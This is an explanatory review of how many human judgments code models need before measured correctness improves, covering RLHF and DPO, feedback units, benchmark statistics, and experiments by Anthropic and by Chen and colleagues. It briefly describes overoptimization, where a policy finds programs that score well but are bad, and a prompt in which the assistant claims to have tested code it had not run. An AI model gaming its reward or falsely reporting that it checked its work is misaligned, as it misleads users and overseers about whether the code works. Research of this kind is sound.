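# How much human feedback code models need before their reliability measurably improves

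## Human feedback on code and how reliability is measured

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. It learns most of what it knows from existing text and source code, and its developers then adjust it in a second, much smaller phase of training. This second phase can include human feedback, in which people read or run the model's programs and record their judgments. Such feedback is expensive. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. It is therefore useful to know how many judgments a developer has to buy before a test can detect that the programs fail less often.

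No known study varies the number of programmers' judgments used to train a model and then measures correctness on tests that neither the model nor the programmers have seen. Some experiments count human judgments but measure how much people like the output, while others measure correctness but take their labels from automatic tests or another model. Interpreting either kind requires knowing how judgments are used to train a model, what "fails less often" means, and how large a test must be to show it.

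### From judgments to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the steps for InstructGPT, the company's first product to use the method. InstructGPT was a general assistant, but the steps are the same for code.

People first write demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model being trained is called the policy. The policy then writes two or more programs for the same prompt, and a person says which is better. Two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better, make a comparison (or preference pair), the unit in which developers usually count feedback. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They train it to give higher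 numbers to answers that people preferred. Finally, the policy writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

After people finish the comparisons, the reward model judges programs in their place, as many as the developers choose to sample. This allows a limited number of human judgments to train a large model, but it also repeats the reward model's mistakes many times.

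A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects comparisons to scores. If the reward model gives program A the score r(A) and program B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person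 chose B. A surprising label therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one does, and mistaken labels are often surprising.

The formula does not account for whether either program works. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong. This happens easily with code. A careful programmer can correctly pick the less broken of two broken programs, producing a valid comparison that contains no working program.

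The last step needs a brake. A reward model is a rough copy of human judgment, and a policy that chases its score hard enough will find programs that score well and are bad. The name for this is overoptimization. Developers hold it back by having the policy maximize

reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it began and the less its score can improve. OpenAI also mixed a small fraction of the original training text into this step, because training on customers' tasks alone made the model worse on some academic benchmarks. This worked better than increasing β. Feedback can therefore raise one measure and lower another, which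 complicates any count of the judgments a model needs.

OpenAI's main result was that its labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The feedback training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, and OpenAI describes it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If the same holds for code, feedback should make a model more consistent at what it can already do some of the time, but it would be a poor way to teach a programming technique the model has never produced.

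In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The optimal policy under the KL-limited objective has a known formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term cancels. Each comparison can then train the policy directly by raising the probability of the preferred program relative to the other.

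A verifiable reward also removes human judgment of the output. A computer runs the program against unit tests (small automatic checks that a given input produces the right output), and the result becomes the training score. People may have written the tests, but nobody needs to read the program. Developers can also use tests to build comparisons in which a passing program is preferred to a failing one, so a comparison does not necessarily involve a person.

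The source of the programs being compared also matters. Lambert reports a common working assumption that feedback helps most when it is on-policy, meaning that it concerns outputs of the current version of the model, or at least of closely related models. Models differ in how they write and what mistakes they make, and a model learns little from a label on a mistake it never makes. Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, perhaps partly because so little is public. As of 2026, by his account, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

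### Units of feedback

Comparisons are one of the things studies count. The simplest ones record which of two programs is better. Many labelling interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to a choice between A and B before fitting the reward model.

A correct/incorrect label applies to one program, without comparing it to another. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers are similar, but they may record pleasure or annoyance and have little to do with correctness. Some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, can use these labels without paired comparisons. A written comment can identify the error ("the loop stops one item early"), which helps in fixing it. Programmers also give feedback during ordinary work when they accept or ignore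 lines suggested by a code editor. They are not asked to judge the code, though, and they sometimes accept suggestions for reasons other than correctness, for instance because fixing a flawed draft is quicker than starting from nothing.

Adding these counts gives a meaningless total, because the units measure different things and carry different amounts of information. An either/or label carries at most one bit, while a comment can carry much more, or nothing if it is vague.

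Even the two simplest units of feedback, correct/incorrect labels and pairwise comparisons, do not convert at a fixed rate. Two labels on programs for the same prompt yield a comparison only if they differ. If the model solves a task half the time, two independent attempts differ half the time, so 1,000 pairs of attempts (2,000 labels) give about 500 comparisons. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the same number of labels gives only about 180. Labels therefore yield fewer comparisons as the model's success rate rises above 50%. Comparisons cannot be converted back into labels, because no number of them is enough to determine what share of the programs work.

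The number of comparisons can also be misleading. OpenAI's labellers ranked several outputs at a time, and ranking four programs produces six pairwise comparisons. A dataset of 6,000 comparisons could therefore come from 6,000 separate decisions on 6,000 prompts, or from 1,000 rankings on 1,000 prompts. The six comparisons from one ranking share a prompt, a labeller and any misunderstanding that labeller had, so they provide less information than six separate comparisons on different prompts.

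### What counts as reliable

The most common measure of correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single attempt passes all the tests. The tests should be hidden from both the model and the labeller. Otherwise a program can pass those particular tests and still fail at the task. The classic benchmark of this kind is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it are more demanding, because the model has to fix a real bug in a real software project.

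A user who relies on a model every day also cares about repeated success. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. To get eight in a row 90% of the time, the model would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

If a model's pass@1 is 90%, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times in a row can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, depending on how its failures are distributed. The chance is 43% if the model solves every task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, and 90% if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Feedback could move a model within that range without changing its pass@1, and a study that reports only pass@1 would not show the change.

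Security defects need to be counted separately because functional tests can miss them. A program that pastes a user's input straight into a database command may pass every functional test and still let an attacker read the whole database. The usual measure is the share of programs in which a reviewer or scanning tool finds a known type of weakness, so its accuracy depends on the reviewer or tool.

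All of these differ from approval, which is how often people judge an output correct or better, whether or not it is. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so METR does not read the result as a hard limit on what they can do. Still, the result means that training on maintainers' judgments could make patches much more acceptable without raising pass@1.

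Labellers also sometimes approve programs that fail, so a rise in approval is weak evidence that correctness has risen. An experiment that reports only approval therefore doesn't establish whether the model became more reliable.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of that chance variation) is

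√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a pass rate is largest when the pass rate is 50%. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, that maximum is 3.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of nearly 8 points either way. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error is 2.3 points.

Now suppose that feedback has raised the true pass rate from 50% to 52%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Statisticians call that chance the power of the test. If the old and new models each face their own random set of tasks, the number needed for each model is

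n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The calculation gives about 9,800 tasks, about sixty times as many as HumanEval has. With a starting score of 90%, it gives about 3,200, because scores near 100% vary less.

The comparison needs far fewer tasks if both models get the same ones. Most tasks then don't affect the difference between the models, because both pass or both fail. If 6% of tasks go from fail to pass and 4% from pass to fail, the net gain is again 2 points, and about 2,000 tasks suffice. For the same net gain, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the share of outcomes that change, so a round of fine-tuning that changes many outcomes in both directions is harder to assess than one that changes few.

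The same arithmetic gives the smallest gain that HumanEval can reliably detect. With separate samples of 164 tasks, a gain must be about 15 points for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With shared tasks and 10% of outcomes changing, it must be about 7 points. A true gain of 2 points amounts to about three extra tasks. A study that finds "no significant improvement" on HumanEval after feedback may therefore have missed a gain that many developers would pay for.

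Making several attempts at each task averages out the luck of single attempts, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, so ten attempts at each of 164 tasks measure reliability less precisely than one attempt at each of 1,640. The training run itself is a third source of chance, which no amount of testing removes. Two runs on the same judgments, in different random orders, produce somewhat different models. To attribute a gain to the number of judgments, one would want several training runs at each number, which few experiments have the budget for.

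### Benchmarks that still separate models in late 2026

Even a large benchmark is no use if every model passes nearly all of it, and the strongest models now pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. R&D World (2026) collected the scores that developers had published by June, and four Anthropic models scored between 88.6% and 95.5%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as another reason to stop using the benchmark. The tasks or their solutions may have been in the models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory.

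OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presents it as a harder and more varied successor, built from code that models had not yet seen. It separated models in June 2026, when R&D World's figures ranged from 58.6% to 80.3%. But scores depend heavily on who runs the benchmark. Morph's *AI Coding Benchmarks 2026* (2026), a vendor's compilation from September, lists a top score of 89.9% among results that developers report for their own models, and 61.5% on Scale AI's public leaderboard, which standardizes the software around each model. Different models hold the two records, so the software does not explain the whole 28-point gap. Still, a before-and-after comparison on this benchmark is informative only if both models run in the same setup.

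The AI company Cognition designed FrontierCode's tasks to meet production standards. At launch, the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest of its three sets, and the best open-source model scored 3.8%, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A later model, Claude Fable 5, reached 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The hardest set would be useless for a small research model for the opposite reason to SWE-bench Verified, because the model would fail too many tasks both before and after feedback to show whether it had improved. The same open-source model scored 37% on the easiest set, where an improvement would be easier to detect. Old benchmarks such as HumanEval can also remain informative for weak models long after they have become too easy for the strongest ones.

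OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares six recent models on several newer benchmarks. Their scores vary most on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through the command line.

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Does it separate strong models? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6–95.5% (R&D World, four models) | Hardly: near its ceiling and contaminated |
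| SWE-bench Pro | 58.6–80.3% (R&D World, five models) | Yes, in a fixed setup |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1–57.9% (OpenAI, six models) | Yes |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6–53.5% (OpenAI, six models) | In part: the top three lie within 0.2 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.4–74.1% (OpenAI, six models) | Barely |

DeepSWE is a useful case because it is new and not saturated. It has 113 tasks, according to *DeepSWE and the End of Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a blog post about its release in July. With one attempt per task, a score in the low seventies has a standard error of about 4 points, so the whole range in OpenAI's table is less than two standard errors wide. OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra ahead of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol by 74.1% to 72.7%, but in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra is behind by 68% to 72%. The setups may differ, but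 chance alone could easily produce both results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the two sources agree closely, with Astra at 56% to 58% and Sol at 37%.

Indices that average several benchmarks are steadier but harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the firm's general index and none on its coding index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points on the coding index, mainly because it scored 14 points lower on a question-answering component, where it omitted key facts more often than its predecessor. Someone who saw only the 3-point drop might conclude that the model had become worse at writing code.

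### How many votes a small preference needs

Approval has its own arithmetic, and it is no more forgiving. Researchers usually measure it as a win rate: people see one output from each of two models and vote for the better one, so that equally good models get 50% each. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, asks how many votes it takes to detect a real difference. Writing δ for the distance of the true win rate from 50%, the number of decisive votes (ties thrown away) at 80% power is

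n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²)

A win rate of 52% (δ = 0.02) requires about 4,900 votes, compared with about 790 at 55% and about 200 at 60%. Lee prefers 90% power, which changes the formula to 2.63/δ² and raises the requirement at 52% to about 6,600. These votes only measure a difference and are in addition to any judgments used in training.

Lee examined existing collections of human votes to see how often such small margins occur. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put their own questions to two anonymous models, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Six of these pairs (17.6%) were within 10 points of a tie, and the typical one of these six needed about 500 votes for 90% power.

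Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of distributing votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, a small first round of votes can identify them, and the remaining votes can go to those prompts. When Lee replayed real votes under this two-stage plan, it brought no gain on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with its own human votes, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, a gain too small to make much practical difference.

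Lee's more practical advice is to use a curated set of prompts, because votes vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena and, Lee argues, margins are larger. The first claim is well supported, since variation between prompts is about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena. The second is doubtful, since the paper's table shows a median margin of 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and MT-Bench is also lower at the other two points of the distribution in the table. A separate comparison at equal numbers of votes does favour MT-Bench, but it includes only 15 pairs of models.

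Lee's suggestion of a pilot study, with 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ before a full evaluation, also needs care. In Lee's example, 50 votes give a win rate of 56%, which implies a requirement of 731 votes. But the standard error on 50 votes is 7 points, larger than the 6-point margin being estimated. A pilot of that size can reveal a very large margin but little else, so the true requirement could be under 100 votes or many thousands.

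All these numbers assume that the votes are independent. Lee finds no sign that this assumption fails on Chatbot Arena, where almost every vote on a given pair of models concerns a different prompt. It may fail in a study of code if a few programmers cast all the votes, because one person's taste in variable names then affects hundreds of them. Lee's worst-case calculation, which treats all the votes as a single group with a shared leaning, shows that even a slight correlation can greatly increase the number of votes needed. Detecting a 55% win rate at 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes, but 1,174 if the correlation between votes is 0.0001 and more than 10,000 if it is 0.001.

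Lee used BigCodeArena, where people vote on two models' programs after seeing both the source code and the result of running it. The votes measure approval, though the voters are better informed than usual. Of 66 pairs of models, 27 (41%) were within 10 points of a tie, more than twice the share on Chatbot Arena. Lee estimates that a pair this close typically requires about 1,364 votes. Lee attributes the high share of close pairs to people being able to see whether each program works, which leaves them to disagree about readability, efficiency and the look of the interface.

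The explanation is plausible, but the figures are less reliable than they appear. The BigCodeArena analysis included model pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes, while the Chatbot Arena analysis required at least 200. With 10 votes, a model that people truly prefer 65% of the time will appear to be within 10 points of a tie almost half the time. Some of the 27 near-ties are therefore probably noise, and the lower threshold may partly explain the contrast with Chatbot Arena. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Lee reports a median margin of 4.9 points among the near-ties, for which the paper's formula gives about 1,095 votes, not 1,364. The 10 models the paper mentions can form only 45 pairs, not 66.

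A team that fine-tunes a code model and then collects 200 independent, decisive votes has about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, but only about a 9% chance of detecting one of 52%.

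## General chat feedback and Python performance in Anthropic's 2022 experiment

In 2022 Anthropic trained chat assistants on people's judgments of ordinary conversation. It then gave the same training to models that write Python, and the larger ones went on to solve more programming problems (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Automatic tests measured the outcome, so the result concerns correctness. Because people had judged chat rather than code, the experiment comes close to a trial of zero code labels.

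### What the workers compared

Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and through the freelance site Upwork. Each worker chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one task, the worker picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, the worker tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which Anthropic then treated as the worse one in training. Anthropic didn't ask the workers to test the models' programming, and Bai and colleagues think most of the workers had little programming expertise.

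The dataset behind the coding result held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so the 140,000 came from roughly 35,000 conversations. The labels were noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Workers also often preferred replies containing broken web links, an easy error to catch, which suggests they might also miss subtle bugs.

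The workers' comparisons contained hardly any code, but Anthropic had first trained the reward model, which it calls a "preference model", on other human judgments, in the form of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers, including answers about programming. Bai and colleagues say this earlier material may have included a small amount of code. The total number of code judgments was therefore small but unknown.

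### HumanEval scores by model size and number of attempts

Anthropic used models of seven sizes: 13, 42, 197 and 810 million parameters, and 2.7, 13 and 52 billion (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). It fine-tuned them on Python code from GitHub, then ran its usual RLHF with chat prompts and the chat reward model. Training was unstable for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, so the coding results leave it out.

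On HumanEval, pass@1 fell for the small models and rose for the larger ones. The same split appeared on Anthropic's tests of general knowledge and reasoning, where Bai and colleagues place the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. The coding results don't give a more precise estimate because they leave out the 2.7-billion-parameter model, so they include no model between 810 million and 13 billion parameters.

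The small models may have lost performance because models with 52 billion parameters had written almost all the replies that the workers compared. A much smaller model writes differently, so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data. The small models may also have had less capacity to learn a conversational style without losing other abilities.

For the largest model, Anthropic also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, with k ranging from 1 to 100. If the model solves a task once in 50 attempts on average, it has a 2% chance of solving it in one attempt and an 87% chance in 100, so pass@100 comes close to measuring whether the model can solve a task at all. RLHF improved the score at every k.

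For that comparison, Anthropic tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and reported the best result at each number of allowed attempts, k. It did this because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which hurts when many attempts are allowed. Choosing settings on the same 164 tasks used for the final score inflates both models' scores. This bias probably cancels for the most part when the models are compared, but perhaps not exactly.

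Bai and colleagues call the gain modest, and a prompt alone, with no feedback training, did slightly better than RLHF. When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse programs, the RLHF models did no better than the models they had started from. This matters for reliability because programmers who ask for help with an existing project often supply buggy code.

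### Existing ability or noise

The prompt is the best evidence that feedback drew out ability the models already had, because a prompt can improve performance without changing any of the model's parameters. It described a helpful, honest assistant and included a few short conversations, a couple of them about coding. It presented the HumanEval problem as a user's request and had the assistant begin its reply by claiming to have tested the function and found it correct.

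Askell and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier using no human comparisons, only a prompt of 14 invented conversations that two of the researchers wrote without much refinement. The prompt lowered the small models' HumanEval scores and noticeably raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The pattern held on QuixBugs, a second set of short programming problems.

A plausible mechanism is that a model trained on GitHub files learns to continue them as their authors would, including the careless ones. A prompt or chat feedback would then shift it towards text whose writer is trying to give a correct answer. This would also account for the rise in pass@100. If RLHF had only concentrated the model on the answers it was already most likely to give, pass@1 should have risen while pass@100 stayed flat or fell. The rise does not require a new skill, though, because the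 prompt produced a higher pass@k than RLHF at many values of k.

The results on general language tests were similar. The larger RLHF models beat their starting models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the two performed about equally well when it contained some. Examples in the prompt seem to have provided much of the same benefit as the feedback.

Bai and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which they present as a conjecture. During much of training they found that

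gain in reward ∝ √(KL divergence from the starting policy)

The reward should rise linearly with the square root of the KL divergence while the policy has changed only a little, because a change of size ε raises the reward in proportion to ε and the divergence in proportion to ε². The researchers suggest that training in this range might amount to focusing the model on behaviour it already has, and that new skills might begin where the relation stops being linear. This argument is weaker than the prompt result. A linear relation shows that the policy is still near its starting point, but a small change could in principle still teach the model something, and the measurements came from chat.

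The modest gain on HumanEval could be noise, since it may well be smaller than the roughly 7 points that 164 shared tasks can reliably detect. Improvement at every k adds less evidence than it seems to, because each k uses the same tasks and the same trained model. However, the split between small and large models recurs across many benchmarks, which chance would not easily produce. The direction of the effect in large models is therefore believable, but its size is uncertain, as is the prompt's narrow lead over RLHF.

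### What more comparisons and weekly rounds added

Anthropic did not vary the number of comparisons and retest the code models. It did measure how the reward model improved with more data. Accuracy here means the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the worker chose, so it measures agreement with workers and has no direct connection to working programs. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted

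accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, which the paper uses elsewhere, each doubling of the data adds about 1 percentage point. Making the reward model about four times larger has the same effect. A 52-billion-parameter reward model would reach about 68% with 8,000 comparisons and 71.5% with 80,000, and if the trend continued it would need 800,000 to reach 75%.

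The formula roughly fits one kind of data. When the same researchers trained reward models on comparisons of text summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula described it. Results for code could follow a pattern different from both.

A second experiment tested how long a policy can train against such a reward model before the scores become unreliable. Anthropic split the 140,000 comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and scored them with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own replies. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. This check may miss some overoptimization, because two reward models trained on the same workers' choices can share mistakes.

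Anthropic's remedy was to collect feedback on better replies. For about five weeks, it retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly and had workers compare replies from the newest policies. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings.

To separate these causes, Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of replies from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from the weekly rounds, and 15,000 in which an early reward model had first picked the best of several replies (usually 16). Workers preferred the second policy, so the source of the comparisons mattered even when their number was the same. The weekly rounds can't explain the whole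 difference, because another third of the mixture also came from improved replies, and the workers' judgment had probably improved over the project.

This was a gain in approval. The Python models trained only on the earlier data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weekly rounds would have made programs more correct.

New comparisons also became harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of comparisons between the original model's replies, but on only 67% of those from the weekly rounds. When both replies are good, it is harder to predict which one a person will choose.

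### Later tests on the same comparisons

Anthropic released its comparisons, and other researchers have since trained newer models on them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. For their coding score, they averaged pass@10 on two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scored one attempt per task on HumanEval.

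| Study and model | Chat comparisons | Method | Coding score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 13B | 60,908 | PPO | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 13B | 60,908 | DPO | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 13B | 158,530 | DPO | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 43,835 (helpfulness) | DPO | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 42,537 (harmlessness) | DPO | 66.5 | 61.0 |
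| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 43,835 (helpfulness) | DPO | 84.1 | 79.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 42,537 (harmlessness) | DPO | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Only one of the seven runs improved, and by less than a point. The three losses in Kim and colleagues' runs were each six to nine of HumanEval's 164 tasks, so none is convincing alone, but they are consistent. In the same four runs, the models' agreement with workers' choices rose by 3 to 9 points. More data did not prevent coding losses in Ivison and colleagues' DPO runs. Using less data did not reliably prevent them either. When Kim and colleagues trained the Llama model on a random 5% of the helpfulness comparisons, it solved 12 fewer tasks than before, twice the loss with the full set.

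These results don't repeat Anthropic's gain, but they don't refute it either, because the experiments differ in important ways. Anthropic used PPO, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO gave coding scores 2.9 points higher than DPO on average across five datasets. The newer models also learned from replies written by other, older models. Perhaps most important, all three had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Anthropic's Python models had not. If chat feedback helps mainly by getting a model to attempt the task properly, it had little left to add to the newer models.

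*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), a broader study, is consistent with that reading. It examines preference training on models that had already been fine-tuned. Correctness on coding tasks fell in 47.4% of cases, stayed flat in 36.8% and improved in 15.8%. The study covers preference training in general, so it provides little evidence about chat feedback in particular.

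Some drops in HumanEval scores come from a change in output format. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a model whose pass@1 fell almost to zero after training on feedback from another AI model, although people were about as satisfied with its code as before. The model had started adding explanations to its programs, and the test harness could not run the result. The same change could partly explain a small drop after chat training.

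### The implied minimum number of code labels

Anthropic's result implies that a large model trained only to continue Python files needs few or no human comparisons of code to improve somewhat. It doesn't show how many more correct programs a given number of chat comparisons would produce, because Anthropic tested the code models at only one dataset size and a prompt did at least as well as the feedback. The result also doesn't carry over to the models developers use now, which have already had instruction training. Later evidence suggests that general chat feedback is more likely to make these models slightly worse than to improve them.

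The result sets a standard for any claim about code labels. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 judgments of programs and its pass rate rises by 3 points. Before crediting those judgments, the developer would need to test the original model with a good prompt, and also test a copy trained on 5,000 chat comparisons instead. If either improves as much, the judgments of code have added nothing measurable.

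## Training on 122 written comments about failed programs

A year after Anthropic's experiment, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) collected human feedback on code itself for *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. Annotators explained in writing what was wrong with programs that had failed their tests. The researchers used unit tests to choose which repaired programs to train the model on. With 122 written comments (by their count), the model's correctness, measured by pass@1, rose from 26% to 36%.

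The model was the 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen-Mono, an open model whose final stage of training was on Python code. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginners' exercises, each with a reference solution and three unit tests. Chen and colleagues put one test in the prompt to show the expected input and output, and held back the other two to check the programs.

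### From a failed program to a training example

CodeGen generated 30 programs for every task. The researchers sent annotators only the 321 tasks on which none of the 30 passed. For each of these tasks, an annotator looked at up to ten of the failed programs and picked one that seemed easy to fix. The annotator then wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to correct it, without giving whole lines of code, and repaired the program by hand with as few changes as possible.

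One task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers. Given −5, 10, 20 and 30, it returns 25 instead of 60. The test in the prompt contains no negative numbers, so the program passes it. The annotator explains that the code adds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and that it should ignore negatives and zero. The repair adds one line that keeps only numbers above zero.

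The next step needs a model that can use such a comment to repair the program, and CodeGen rarely could. With one worked example in the prompt, 2.0% of its repairs passed the tests. When the comment was about a different program, 0.4% passed, so the content of the comment did matter. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeGen on 44 tasks, using the failed program, the comment and the annotator's own repair. This repair model attempted 128 other tasks 30 times each. About 19% of its attempts passed, and it produced at least one working program for 78 of the tasks (61%).

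Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the original CodeGen on one working repair for each of the 78 tasks, with only the task description as input. The final model therefore never receives a comment, in training or in use.

### Results on 100 other tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting model on 100 tasks kept out of training. For comparison, they fine-tuned CodeGen on other programs for the same training tasks.

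| Programs used for fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' repairs | 33% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own comments (one example in the prompt) | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own comments (two examples) | 25% | 59% |
| The repair model's repairs, from human comments | 36% | 68% |

Training on MBPP's solutions didn't raise pass@1, even though they are correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that the solutions are too unlike the code CodeGen generates. CodeGen assigns a very low probability to more of them than of the repairs, which keep most of the model's original code. This fits the common assumption that feedback works best on a model's own outputs.

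The comparison with InstructGPT is harder to interpret because the experiment changed two things at once. InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the comments. Its comments were worse than the human ones. In a sample of 50, 14% said the program needed no changes and 8% were irrelevant. Using InstructGPT on more tasks (50, 100 and 200) helped a little, but the results were always worse than with human comments.

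The table omits two alternatives that require less human effort. One is training on CodeGen's own correct programs. CodeGen had solved 653 of the 974 tasks at least once, and the unit tests can identify those programs without human effort. Training on them might have produced part of the gain, since they are correct and in the model's own style. The other is a better prompt, which might have helped as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Some of the improvement may also reflect better formatting rather than better programming, because 36% of the human comments in the sample concerned formatting and 30% concerned logic.

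### 122 or 172 comments

The 122 comments consist of the 44 that trained the repair model and the 78 that led to a working repair. However, annotators had to comment on all 128 tasks in the second group, because nobody could know in advance which repairs would pass. The method therefore needed 44 + 128 = 172 comments, 41% more than the reported 122.

An annotation took 27 minutes on average and earned the worker $23.

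| Count | Comments | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that contributed to training | 122 | 55 | $2,806 |
| Comments the method needed | 172 | 77 | $3,956 |

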